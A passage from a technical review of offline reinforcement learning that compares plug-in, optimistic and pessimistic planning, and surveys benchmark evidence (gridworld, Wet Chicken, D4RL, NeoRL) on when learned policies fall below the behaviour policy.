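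The eleven-action example shows how this can be true. Suppose the log has 90 trials of the familiar action and one of each rare action. In one environment, all ten rare actions succeed 10% of the time, as before. In another, one of them succeeds 90% of the time instead. Each entry is the average value over possible logs, assuming that the familiar action's estimate is 0.5 and that ties are broken at random.

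| Choice | All rare actions bad | One rare action good |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Behaviour policy | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Plug-in | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Optimistic | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Pessimistic | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Plug-in planning has the smallest maximum regret over the two environments, at 0.32 compared with 0.40 for each of the other rules. Yet it falls 0.22 below the behaviour policy in the first environment, while the pessimistic rule never falls below it. Missing a much better action counts as heavily in the regret as abandoning a good familiar one, but only the second mistake puts a rule below the behaviour policy.

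Comparing rules environment by environment does not identify a best one either. Xiao, Wu and colleagues prove that for any rule there are environments where its regret exceeds that of another minimax-optimal rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

One criterion does favour pessimism. It divides the regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when we already know which action is best. The standard error is a rough measure of this difficulty. It is about 0.05 in the first environment, where the best action has 90 trials, and 0.3 in the second, where it has one. The worst ratio across the two environments is then about 5 for plug-in planning and 1.3 for the pessimistic rule. In general, the pessimistic rule's ratio grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of logged trials, while the ratios for the other two rules can grow faster.

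This result is consistent with the failure that Rashidinejad and colleagues construct. Their worst case covers only environments in which the log samples the best action well, whereas the minimax criterion with fixed counts also includes those in which the best action is sampled least. When the log comes from a competent operator, it is usually more plausible that the best action is well sampled. Even without that assumption, pessimism often has an advantage. Xiao, Wu and colleagues show that if a random subset of the actions is well sampled and each of the others appears once, the pessimistic rule usually has a better regret bound than the optimistic one. With one well-sampled action out of eleven, the probability that its bound is better is at least 10/11. In their simulations, the pessimistic rule also tends to have lower actual regret.

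Xiao, Lee and colleagues object that most benchmark logs are collected unrealistically, using a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy, and that this favours pessimistic methods. They may be right about completely new environments, but an established factory or hospital probably has a log of roughly this kind, and it also has the most to lose by abandoning its current policy.

### Policies that keep learning after deployment

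All these rules fix the choice before deployment. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) instead train a policy that can react to the rewards it receives. They train it to do well on average across many models that fit the logged data, rather than in the single most likely one.

One test of this uses a choice between two actions, repeated 100 times. The log contains only the first action, which succeeds half the time. A policy trained with a large enough penalty always takes the first action. A policy trained without a penalty tries the second action for a while and then keeps whichever seems better. It earns slightly less than the penalised policy if the second action is worse, and much more if the second action is better.

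Suppose a policy tries the unknown action for ten of the 100 rounds. If that action succeeds 10% of the time, the policy loses 10 × 0.4 = 4 of the 50 expected successes. If the action succeeds 90% of the time and the policy keeps choosing it, the policy gains 40. A fixed plan that wrongly chose the unknown action would lose 40.

The policy can therefore still do worse than the behaviour policy, but feedback on its results limits the loss. This makes full pessimism less necessary where a few bad outcomes are acceptable and feedback comes quickly. Feedback helps much less in a hospital, where a failed trial may kill a patient, or in crop management, where results come slowly.

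## How often it happens in small benchmark problems

Researchers who build a simulated environment know its real transition probabilities, so they can calculate any policy's value exactly. They can also draw as many logs as they like from the same behaviour policy. Several groups used such environments between 2019 and 2022 to compare plug-in planning with the behaviour policy.

### The test procedure

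Laroche and colleagues set the pattern in 2019. Each repetition has four steps:

1. Run the behaviour policy in the simulated environment until the log has the required number of trajectories.
2. Build the maximum-likelihood model from the log and plan in it.
3. Evaluate the planned policy with the real transition probabilities.
4. Record the result, discard the log and start again.

The third step needs no sampling, because solving a system of 25 or 50 linear equations, one per state, gives the policy's value. The only randomness left in the result comes from the log and, in some benchmarks, the environment.

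Laroche and colleagues repeat this 100,000 times for each log size. In each run, every algorithm learns from the same log, so none scores worse merely because its data were worse. Every policy in their gridworld has a value between 0 and 0.6, so the standard error of a mean over 100,000 runs is below 0.001. The 1%-CVaR is the average of the worst 1,000 runs.

To compare results across environments, they use the normalised performance

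[ρ(π, M) − ρ(β, M)] / [ρ(π*, M) − ρ(β, M)],

which is 0 for the behaviour policy, 1 for the optimal policy and negative for a loss.

### The gridworld

The gridworld is a square of 25 cells. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and tries to reach the top right corner by requesting moves up, down, left or right, a quarter of which go astray. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and ends the trajectory, and nothing else brings any reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, a policy's value therefore measures its speed. The best policy is worth 0.6, the same as reaching the goal in exactly 11 steps. The behaviour policy is worth 0.4, the same as reaching it in 19. (If arrival times vary, the average must be longer than this, because early arrivals count for more.)

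The logs range from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. On average, plug-in planning beats the behaviour policy, but it remains well below the optimum and does not improve steadily as the log grows. Laroche and colleagues attribute both shortcomings to "fairly frequent" catastrophic policies.

The 1%-CVaR is much worse than the mean and sometimes poor even for very large logs. A log of 10,000 trajectories has at least 189,000 steps, or about 1,900 per state-action pair on average, but some pairs appear only once or twice.

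### The same gridworld with random logs

When a uniformly random policy collects the data, the mean no longer dips, and plug-in planning becomes safe at 100 trajectories when its 1%-CVaR is compared with the original behaviour policy.

In 100 trajectories, these logs contain about 50 trials of every action even in the least-visited cells, assuming that an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. A uniformly random agent moves in each direction a quarter of the time, because the slips cancel out. Every trajectory ends by entering the goal from one of the goal's two neighbouring cells, and by symmetry each neighbour accounts for half of the entries. A visit to a neighbour leads to the goal with probability 1/4, so each neighbour receives two visits per trajectory on average. That makes about 200 visits in 100 trajectories, split about evenly among the four actions. All other cells receive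 more visits.

The difference between the two experiments must come from which actions the logs cover, not from how many steps they contain. Random trajectories are long, averaging about 107 steps, so 100 of them contain roughly 10,700 steps. But a thousand trajectories from the behaviour policy contain more steps than that, and plug-in planning still has bad runs with very large logs from that policy.

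### Randomly generated problems

Plug-in planning might do unusually badly in a single gridworld, so Laroche and colleagues also generated a new environment for every repetition. Each state has four actions, and each action leads to one of four possible next states. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the state that is hardest to reach from the start under the optimal policy. The main text gives the number of states as 50, but the appendix gives 25. The correct number is probably 50, since Nadjahi and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, state that both papers used 50.

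The quality of the behaviour policy, η, runs from 0.1 to 0.9. It places the policy between uniformly random choice (0) and the optimum (1):

ρ(β, M) = η ρ(π*, M) + (1 − η) ρ(uniform, M).

The program first builds a behaviour policy that chooses actions according to their optimal values, with enough randomness to lower the policy's value halfway from the optimum to the target. It then repeatedly picks a state at random and shifts a tenth of the probability from the best action to another, until the policy's value reaches the target. The logs contain from 10 to 2,000 trajectories.

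When the behaviour policy has quality 0.1, plug-in planning is one of the two best methods tested, both on average and in its worst runs. When the quality is 0.9, its mean performance is only slightly below that of three corrected algorithms, but its average over the worst 1% of runs (1%-CVaR) is below the behaviour policy's performance.

The normalised scale exaggerates this contrast. A policy of quality q has a normalised performance of (q − η)/(1 − η), where η is the quality of the behaviour policy, so uniformly random choice scores −0.11 when η is 0.1 and −9 when η is 0.9. The same loss of reward looks nine times as large in the second case. Laroche and colleagues point out that −0.5 is still a good performance when η is 0.9, and it corresponds to a drop in quality from 0.9 to 0.85. In both cases, though, a negative score means the policy is worse than the behaviour policy.

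The poor behaviour policies are also much more random than the good ones. Plug-in planning may do well against them because they leave so much room for improvement, or because their logs cover the alternative actions so well. The benchmark varies quality and randomness together, so it cannot separate these two explanations.

In the gridworld, the worst 1% of runs come from unlucky logs of a single environment, whereas in the random problems some of the worst runs may come from environments where plug-in planning does badly with most logs. The risk in a user's own environment could therefore be much higher or lower than the figure for the whole collection.

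### Variations on the random problems

These behaviour policies are built from the optimal action values, so the action they take most often is the best one in most states, and nearly all the actions they rarely take are worse. Nadjahi and colleagues (2019) change the environment after building the policy by adding a second goal, chosen at random and easier to reach than the first. Some actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes then lead towards a better goal.

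In this version, with a nominal quality of 0.9, plug-in planning is one of the two best methods on average but is still unsafe in the worst 1% of runs. The nominal quality refers to the environment before the change, and the new goal raises the optimum, so the behaviour policy probably has more room for improvement than it would at a true quality of 0.9. Trusting a rare action is also more likely to help when some rare actions are good. Both effects would raise the mean without protecting the worst runs, which fits the results.

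Simão and colleagues (2020) return to the problems with one goal and 50 states, and repeat the experiment 250,000 times. They report the 1%-quantile, the performance level that the worst 1% of runs do not exceed, instead of the 1%-CVaR. They compare plug-in planning with a policy that copies the action frequencies in the log. With a behaviour policy of quality 0.9, plug-in planning has a fairly high mean, but its 1%-quantile is far below that of the copy. This shows only that such poor results occur in at least one run in a hundred, although they write that plug-in planning "often" returns policies much worse than the copy.

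Scholl and colleagues (2022) also use random problems with an added goal, with a behaviour policy of nominal quality 0.9 and 10,000 runs. Several corrected algorithms beat plug-in planning even on average, which they call surprising because the corrections are designed for safety. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because they searched for the best setting of each corrected algorithm on the benchmark itself, and plug-in planning has no setting to adjust. This tuning affects the ranking of the algorithms, but not whether plug-in planning falls below the behaviour policy.

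### Wet Chicken

In the random problems and the gridworld, the worst outcome is a long delay. Wet Chicken, which Scholl and colleagues consider more realistic, adds a waterfall. A boat floats on a river divided into 25 positions, with x from 0 to 4 along the river and y from 0 to 4 across it. The reward rises to 4 per step as the boat nears the waterfall, but a boat that goes over the edge returns to the start at (0, 0).

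The boat can drift, hold (moving back by 1), paddle back (moving back by 2), or move one position left or right. The stream then carries it forward by 0.6y, and turbulence moves it by a random amount of up to 3.5 − 0.6y in either direction. The program rounds the result to the nearest position. Between y = 0 and y = 4, the stream's push grows from 0 to 2.4 and the maximum turbulence falls from 3.5 to 1.1.

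The behaviour policy heads for the middle of the river, (2, 2), and paddles back when it gets there. It takes a random action 10% of the time, so each of the other four actions has a 2% probability. At (2, 2), the stream is 1.2 and the turbulence is at most 2.3, which gives the following results.

| Action at (2, 2) | Probability in the behaviour policy | Chance of going over the waterfall | Average next x if the boat stays on the river |
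|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle back | 92% | 0 | 1.3 |
| Hold | 2% | 0 | 2.2 |
| Drift | 2% | 22% | 2.7 |

Holding is probably an improvement on paddling back, since it keeps the boat closer to the waterfall without immediate danger. Drifting can end in a fall, but if the log contains three trials of it at this position, there is a 48% chance that none of them did, and the model then assigns zero probability to a fall. To improve on the behaviour policy here, the planner has to distinguish a good rare action from a dangerous one with very little data on either.

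With a discount factor of 0.95, the behaviour policy is worth 29.8, uniformly random actions 20.7 and the optimal policy 43.1. Multiplying these by 0.05 gives average rewards per step of about 1.5, 1.0 and 2.2. (The 29.5 behind the earlier calculation of the guarantee belongs to a version that acts at random 20% of the time.)

Over 10,000 runs on Wet Chicken, the 1%-CVaR of plug-in planning is too low to appear on the plot, and Scholl and colleagues do not report its value. The behaviour policy leaves plenty of room for improvement, with a quality of (29.8 − 20.7)/(43.1 − 20.7) ≈ 0.41 on the scale used for the random problems. It is mediocre but very consistent, so its log contains little information about the alternatives. This suggests that poor coverage can produce very bad runs even when the behaviour policy is far from optimal, but Wet Chicken differs from the random problems in many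 other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

It is also less clear here which pairs cause the losses. Laroche and colleagues give unvisited pairs the lowest possible value, which suggests that their losses come from rare pairs. Scholl and colleagues do not specify what value plug-in planning gives unvisited pairs. They mention that one of the corrected algorithms sometimes chose actions missing from the log and improved considerably when those actions were blocked. Unvisited pairs may therefore have contributed to the failures of plug-in planning too.

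### What these measures say about frequency

All four studies report the mean performance of plug-in planning on finite problems and its performance in the worst runs, but not the share of runs that end below the behaviour policy. That share cannot be calculated from the published measures, although they put some limits on it.

- **Mean.** No run can have a normalised performance above 1. If the mean is m, the share of losing runs is therefore at most 1 − m. A mean of 0.6 allows up to 40% of runs to be losses, but it is also compatible with none.
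- **1%-CVaR.** If it is at or above the behaviour policy's value, fewer than 1% of runs are losses. If it is below, at least some runs are losses, but there could be a handful of them or nearly all.
- **1%-quantile.** If it is below the behaviour policy's value, at least 1% of runs are losses.

In the problem with eleven actions, the 1%-CVaR gives little information. The planned policy is worth either 0.5 or 0.1, and the behaviour policy is worth 0.46, so the share of losses can be calculated directly from the mean. The table uses pessimistic filling.

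| Decisions in the log | Mean | 1%-CVaR | Share of runs below the behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.1 | 34% |
| 300 | 0.410 | 0.1 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.495 | 0.1 | 1.2% |

The 1%-CVaR is the same in every row, although the share of losses varies by a factor of almost 30. Once 1% of runs end in the bad policy, the worst 1% are all such runs, so further failures don't change the measure. In the first row, the mean is above the behaviour policy even though one run in eleven is a loss.

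For the benchmarks, the published results support only rough statements.

| Benchmark | Result for plug-in planning | Share of runs below the behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, logs from the behaviour policy | Mean above the behaviour policy, 1%-CVaR below it at some log sizes | Above zero at those sizes |
| Gridworld, at least 100 random trajectories | 1%-CVaR not below the behaviour policy | Under 1% |
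| Random problems with one goal, quality 0.9 | 1%-quantile below that of a copied policy | At least 1% where this holds |
| Wet Chicken | 1%-CVaR too low for the plot | Above zero |

For the gridworld, the mean also limits how common complete failures can be. If a share f of runs produced policies worth almost nothing and the rest were optimal, the mean would be 0.6 × (1 − f), which is above 0.4 only if f is below one third. "Fairly frequent" catastrophes could therefore mean anything from a few per cent of runs to almost a third, and smaller losses could be even more common.

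The missing figure, the share of runs that fall below the behaviour policy, would be easy to count from the existing runs. With 100,000 runs, a share of 1% would have a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. The safe policy improvement requirement limits this same quantity when its margin is zero. Simão and colleagues report the share of runs that beat the behaviour policy, but only in a benchmark with neural networks.

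A count treats a policy worth 0.399 in the gridworld the same as one worth nothing. Counting the losses that exceed each of several margins would avoid this. The 1%-CVaR is still useful alongside such counts because it measures how bad the worst runs are.

### Why there is no general failure rate

An exact share of logs that lead to a loss would still apply to only one combination of problem, log size and behaviour policy. In the problem with eleven actions, 34% of logs with 100 decisions lead to a loss. With two rare actions instead of ten, each still taken 1% of the time, the share drops to about 8% because there are fewer chances for a lucky result. Benchmark designers choose the number of actions, the amount of randomness and the range of log sizes, and each choice affects the share.

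Plug-in planning also estimates some of the benchmarks' probabilities from less data than it could. In the gridworld, the chances of slipping are the same in every cell, but the maximum-likelihood model estimates them separately for each state-action pair. Engelen and colleagues (2025) study problems in which the learner knows that certain pairs share the same probabilities and can pool their data. Ten trajectories from the gridworld's behaviour policy contain at least 189 moves. Pooling these moves would give an estimate of the 75% chance of moving as requested with a standard error of about three percentage points. A planner that used this structure would rarely mistake a lucky slip for a reliable route. The gridworld results therefore apply to a learner without such knowledge, and they are too pessimistic for real applications where that knowledge is available.

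Engelen and colleagues also treat an action missing from the log as unavailable in that state. If other benchmarks adopted this convention for plug-in planning, any remaining losses would come from state-action pairs in the log, although a planner could still lose by missing a good action.

Researchers have since focused mostly on reducing how much data corrected algorithms need. Wienhöft and colleagues (2023) compare their tighter bounds with the standard version of Laroche and colleagues' algorithm on three benchmarks. Engelen and colleagues aim to improve the same algorithm, using four established benchmarks and a new one based on rock-paper-scissors. Galesloot and colleagues (2026) also rely on copying the behaviour policy where counts are low. This work builds on the premise that plug-in planning is unreliable, so the detailed evidence on how it performs in small problems still comes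 mainly from the experiments of 2019 to 2022.

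## The same failure with neural network models

Counting works only when states repeat. The state of a walking robot is a list of joint angles and velocities, and a log almost never contains exactly the same list twice. Nearly every state-action pair then has a count of zero or one, so we can no longer use counts to judge which estimates are reliable. Researchers replace the table with a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state.

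The training principle stays the same. For a state with a single component, the network outputs a mean m(s,a) and a standard deviation σ(s,a), and training adjusts its weights to minimise

Σ [ (s′ − m(s,a))² / (2σ(s,a)²) + log σ(s,a) ],

where the sum runs over all logged transitions. Up to a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, so the result is again a maximum-likelihood model.

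The sum includes only logged pairs, but the network makes a prediction for every other pair too. Suppose a log shows a motor running at 40–60% power, with speed rising in proportion to power. A network may continue that line up to 100%, although the real motor overheats above 80%. Another network that fits the log equally well may predict something different. The programmer has to choose a convention for unvisited pairs in a table, whereas a network's predictions for them depend on its architecture and random initial weights. In the two-action test of Ni and colleagues, networks trained on the same log differed about ten times as much in their predictions of the missing action's reward as in their predictions of the logged action's reward.

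A network can also be better than a table because it pools data from similar state-action pairs, so a single lucky trial is less likely to determine a prediction. But pooling spreads errors too, and a wrong extrapolation may affect predictions across a whole region of states and actions.

### An algorithm without a penalty

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that many offline model-based methods share. The procedure comes from MBPO, an algorithm designed for learners that keep collecting data, and its only protection against model errors is that its simulations are short.

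1. Fit a model to the log by maximum likelihood. Usually this is an ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately.
2. Draw a state from the log and let the current policy act in the model for k steps. This simulated trajectory is called a rollout.
3. Mix the simulated steps with logged ones and use them to train a second network, Q, by moving Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,π(s′)).
4. Change the policy so that it chooses actions with higher Q, and return to step 2.

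Model exploitation arises in the loop from step 4 back to step 2. If the model overestimates the results of running the motor at full power, simulated steps at high power have good outcomes, so Q rises for those actions and the policy chooses them more often. The next rollouts then contain more of them, and all the new data come from the same inaccurate model.

Short rollouts limit how much prediction errors can accumulate. Sims and colleagues use rollouts of one or five steps on their robot tasks, where an episode can last 1,000 steps. Q must estimate all of the return after the last simulated step.

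Two algorithms from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, established the usual response to model exploitation. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, and MOReL stops a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold. Both are based on the assumption that model errors cause the unpenalised procedure to fail.

### When a model reverses the ranking of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition. Two transition models M and M̂ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ with

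ρ(π, M) > ρ(π′, M) and ρ(π′, M̂) > ρ(π, M̂).

The two models rank the policies differently. In the pump log with two lucky trials, for example, constant high speed performs better than the operators' policy in the model but worse in the real factory.

The main theorem states that such a pair of policies exists for practically every imperfect model. It assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and the same known rewards in both models. It also has three further conditions:

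- In each model, at least two of the policies under consideration differ in value.
- The two models do not rank all these policies identically.
- The set of policies includes at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. If the gradients for M and M̂ point in different directions, some small change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other. Stepping forwards and backwards along that change gives the two policies. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout a region, they must do so everywhere, because the values are ratios of polynomials. All policies then have the same ranking in both models, which the second condition excludes.

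The result still holds when the search is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. It does not apply to strictly deterministic policies, because a finite problem has only finitely many of them and the third condition fails. Even for these policies, the paper finds no general guarantee that a useful imperfect model will preserve the ranking.

The paper's small example has three states and two actions. Only the first state gives a reward, which is 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. One action tends to lead to the rewarding state and the other away from it, so always taking the better action is worth 5.70 and always taking the worse one is worth 1.23. The policies compared all take the better action with the same probability θ in every state. The table shows three wrong models. Each one's error is half the largest L1 distance between corresponding rows of the real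 model and the wrong one, and the reversal is the largest amount by which the two models can disagree about a pair of policies.

| Wrong model | Error | Largest reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Real probabilities mixed with 30% uniform chance | 0.14 | 0 |
| Found by random search | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Found by random search | 0.64 | 4.35 |

The model with the largest error does not produce the largest reversal. In the last row, the model's estimated value falls steadily as θ increases while the real value rises, so a planner would choose the worst policy available. The harm depends on whether an error changes how the model ranks the policies, which average prediction accuracy does not measure.

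The theorem is weaker than its title may suggest. If the model strictly prefers a planned policy that falls below the behaviour policy, that is a case of exploitation, but a model can be exploitable without causing such a loss. This is because the two policies it ranks wrongly may differ only slightly, or a planner may never choose either. The theorem also gives no probability for a harmful reversal, and its proof does not extend to the continuous states of robot tasks.

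To exclude negligible cases, the paper also defines ε-exploitation, in which two models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. It uses Lobel and Parr's sharp bound to derive the longest horizon at which this is impossible. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 and ε = 1, that horizon is about 5.5 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.82. Even within that horizon, a planner may choose a policy that is estimated to be better by 0.1 but is actually worse by more than 1, because it picks the policy with the higher estimate however small the difference.

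### States that only the last step can reach

Sims and colleagues argue that, on the standard robot tasks, the unpenalised procedure fails mainly for a different reason: it never corrects Q at states that rollouts reach only on their last step. For example, a robot might start at position 0 on a line and move one position left or right per step, in rollouts of three steps. It can reach position 3 only on the last step, so the rollouts contain position 3 as a next state but never as a state from which the robot acts. Training uses Q at position 3 to update Q at position 2, but no update corrects Q at position 3 itself.

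Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. For a deterministic model, a state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it from a logged state in exactly k steps, but no policy can reach it in fewer. The same problem arises in Q-learning from a fixed log, where an unvisited state-action pair keeps its initial value. If Q at position 3 is 50 and γ is 0.99, then position 2 appears to be worth at least 49.5, apart from rewards, and position 1 at least 49. The policy heads for position 3 because no update corrects the estimate.

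In a neural network, the uncorrected value changes during training, because raising Q at position 2 tends to raise it at position 3, which is a similar input. Suppose the network's value for position 3 is always 1.05 times its value for position 2. Each round of updates then multiplies the estimates by 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04, and after 100 rounds they are 48 times as large. Real training is less regular, but Sims and colleagues observe growth of this kind, with Q-values passing 10^10.

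Edge-of-reach states can make the neural procedure fail, but they do not arise in plug-in planning with a table, because value iteration updates every state in the model on every sweep.

### Replacing the learned model with the real one

If model errors cause the failure, a perfect model should remove it, but if edge-of-reach states cause it, a perfect model should not help as long as the rollouts stay short.

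Sims and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a widely used collection of logs from simulated robots. They replaced the learned model with the simulator that had produced the logs and kept the short rollouts. The uncertainty penalties are then zero, so MOPO, MOReL and the later MOBILE all reduce to the same unpenalised procedure. The table also includes the score of a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate the logged actions. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

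| Robot and log | Cloned policy | Learned model with penalty (MOBILE) | Exact model, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.2 | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 37.6 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 44.0 | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 54.1 | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 16.6 | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.9 | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 70.9 | 87.7 | 7.2 |
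| Walker2d, mixed | 20.3 | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 90.1 | 115.2 | 7.7 |

With an exact model, the learned policy falls below the clone on five of the nine logs, so this can happen without model error. The comparison with MOBILE is less clear because switching to the exact model removes both the model errors and the penalty.

Inflated rewards cannot explain the explosion in Q-values. In rollouts from learned models without a penalty, rewards were no higher than with the real dynamics. On the Walker2d medium-expert log, for example, rewards averaged 3.96 per step under both. Q-values around 10^10 would require rewards of about 10^8 per step at this discount factor.

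The most direct evidence comes from a simpler task, in which an agent moves around a plane with known dynamics. Rollouts last 10 steps and full episodes last 30. When trained with the unpenalised procedure, the agent first improves, then drifts towards places it has not tried, and finally heads for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state, ignoring the rewards. Sims and colleagues then corrected the values at edge-of-reach states only, which were 0.4% of the states in training, and the agent learned a successful policy. Since nothing else changed, the incorrect values at those states must have caused the failure in this task.

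Ni and colleagues provide supporting evidence from learned models. Their method has no uncertainty penalty and ends a rollout only when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold. With the highest threshold, rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps, and the average score is 80.1 on twelve D4RL logs. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement on the logged pairs cuts the average to 22.5. The shorter rollouts stay where the networks agree, so their predictions should be more accurate. It is therefore hard to explain by model error alone why the policies are much worse and their Q-values much too high.

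However, these results do not show that model errors are harmless in general. Sims and colleagues point out that learned models of the D4RL robots are very accurate, which leaves little error to exploit. Both problems may occur together where data are sparse or the environment is more random.

### Scores against the policy that produced the log

The D4RL table compares learned policies with a clone. This is a suitable standard for the medium logs, because each comes from a single policy and its clone should perform much like that policy. The exact-model procedure falls below the clone on two of the three medium logs. The clone is a less suitable standard for the mixed and medium-expert logs, which combine data from several policies. If half of a log comes from a policy scoring 40 and half from one scoring 100, its average return is 70. A learned policy that scores 75 beats that average but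 is still much worse than the better policy.

*NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark closer to the question of whether to replace a working policy. Its 51 logs come from simulated robots, an industrial plant, share trading and the control of energy storage in buildings. Three policies of similar quality produce each log, earning about 25% (low), 50% (medium) or 75% (high) of an expert's return. Each log contains 99, 999 or 9,999 trajectories. Except in the industrial plant, the policies add noise to their actions 20% of the time.

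The baseline can be either the behaviour policy, which includes the noise, or the deterministic policy, which is the same controller without it. For the high-quality Hopper logs, the behaviour policy scores 1,551 and the deterministic policy scores 2,294. Qin and colleagues argue that a company would be running the deterministic policy, so a new policy should have to beat it. The published version of *NeoRL* lists a "degraded baseline" among the faults of earlier benchmarks.

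The benchmark's simplest model-based method, MB-PPO, fits a model by maximum likelihood, starts 10-step rollouts from logged states and improves the policy with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The benchmark includes versions with and without a penalty for departing from a clone of the behaviour policy, and the version without it is the benchmark's closest equivalent of plug-in planning. It also includes MOPO. The table shows results for the medium-quality logs with 999 trajectories, where higher scores are better.

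| Task | Behaviour policy | MB-PPO, no penalty | MOPO | MB-PPO, kept close to clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,568 | −9 | 7,958 | 6,060 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 53 | 20 | 2,312 |
| Walker2d | 2,221 | 1,047 | 731 | 2,814 |
| Industrial plant | −283,121 | −223,842 | −381,155 | −283,838 |
| Share trading | 357 | 698 | 373 | 504 |
| Building energy | 36,900 | 23,093 | 22,586 | 38,951 |

Over all 51 logs, the unpenalised method falls below the behaviour policy 36 times.

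| Domain | Logs | Losses, no penalty | Losses, MOPO | Losses, kept close to clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 27 | 25 | 20 | 2 |
| Industrial plant | 9 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Share trading | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Building energy | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| All | 51 | 36 | 39 | 11 |

Against the deterministic policy, the method that stays close to the clone loses on 18 logs instead of 11. The totals for the other two methods do not change.

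These counts come from conditions that favour the learned policies, because for every method and task Qin and colleagues ran candidate policies in the real simulator and reported the best one, which a user with only a log cannot do. They also used a standard offline method to choose among the policies that all the algorithms had learned for Walker2d. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method's top choice scored 0.09 on average, while picking a policy at random would have scored 0.43.

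Five of the unpenalised method's 15 wins are less impressive because they are against low-quality behaviour policies, in the industrial and trading tasks, that score worse than random actions. The other eight wins in these two domains are stronger results. The industrial logs contain no added noise, so they should cover alternative actions poorly, yet the unpenalised method beats the behaviour policy on all three medium-quality logs. The method can still improve on the behaviour policy with narrow data when there is plenty of room for improvement.

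Larger logs do not reduce the number of losses. The unpenalised method loses on 11 of 15 logs with 99 trajectories, 13 of 15 with 999 and 12 of 15 with 9,999. These counts exclude share trading, which has no logs of the largest size. Extra trajectories from the same policies may add little information about other actions. A flaw in the training procedure, such as uncorrected values at the end of rollouts, would also persist as the log grows.

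Qin and colleagues attribute the poor results to model exploitation. That is plausible, but they do not report what the policies scored in the learned model, so a reader cannot measure the overestimates or rule out the edge-of-reach problem. The building-energy results look like some kind of collapse, because the unpenalised scores all lie between 23,019 and 23,733, while the behaviour policies' scores range from 29,514 to 48,818.

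### Later results

MOPO has 39 losses on NeoRL, but in the scores that Sims and colleagues compile for twelve D4RL logs, it never falls below the clone. COMBO and MOBILE never do either, and RAMBO does so twice. All four methods include some protection against model errors. NeoRL's narrower data probably explain part of the difference between the benchmarks. Tuning may explain another part, since Qin and colleagues wrote their own version of MOPO, which they note is sensitive to its rollout length and penalty size.

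Unpenalised methods have also improved. With long rollouts, the method of Ni and colleagues has an average score at least as high as the clone's on each of the twelve D4RL logs, although on the medium Hopper log it scores only 54.2 to the clone's 54.1. Its policy uses a memory of earlier steps, but a version without memory does nearly as well, averaging 75.8 overall instead of 80.1. Like most researchers in this area, Ni and colleagues tuned the settings for each log by running policies in the real environment.

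*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) follows the common practice of testing on only nine of NeoRL's logs, those with 1,000 trajectories for each of the three robots at each of three quality levels. On the corresponding logs in the 2021 study, the unpenalised method lost on all nine, MOPO lost on six, and the method kept close to the clone lost on none.

Ni and colleagues report average scores of 64.7 for their method on these nine logs and 73.3 for the best conservative method. On a scale where the 2021 study's random score is 0 and its expert score is 100, the behaviour policies average about 41 and the deterministic ones about 48. Both methods are therefore well ahead of these policies on average, though they could still lose on individual logs. The unpenalised method averages 16.7 when rollouts are cut short at the 90% threshold, far below the behaviour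 policies. The nine logs don't include building energy, where both the unpenalised method and MOPO lost every time.

Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *NeoRL-2*, extended the benchmark with more realistic tasks. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes tasks from industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with delayed effects, outside disturbances and limited data. It compares its own method with seven others, including the model-based RAMBO and MOBILE, on seven logs. Of the seven other methods, TD3+BC has the highest total score. It uses no model and adds a term for imitating the logged actions. Protected model-based methods therefore lose the lead they had on D4RL in this comparison, but total scores do not measure how often they fall below the behaviour policy.

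### Prediction errors in a maze

Counting losses requires training and running a policy. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) looks for exploitable errors in the model itself. In one example, a model of a maze lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A person who judged only success might prefer the impossible route, so *RENEW* asks people which of two simulated movements is more realistic and uses their answers to correct the model. It concentrates the questions on places where the members of an ensemble disagree.

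Each network was trained on 500 logged transitions and then corrected using 1,600 comparisons. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, this raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. When the comparisons were spread evenly, the share reached 93.2%. A program that knew the real maze made the comparisons, so the results do not show how well people would do.

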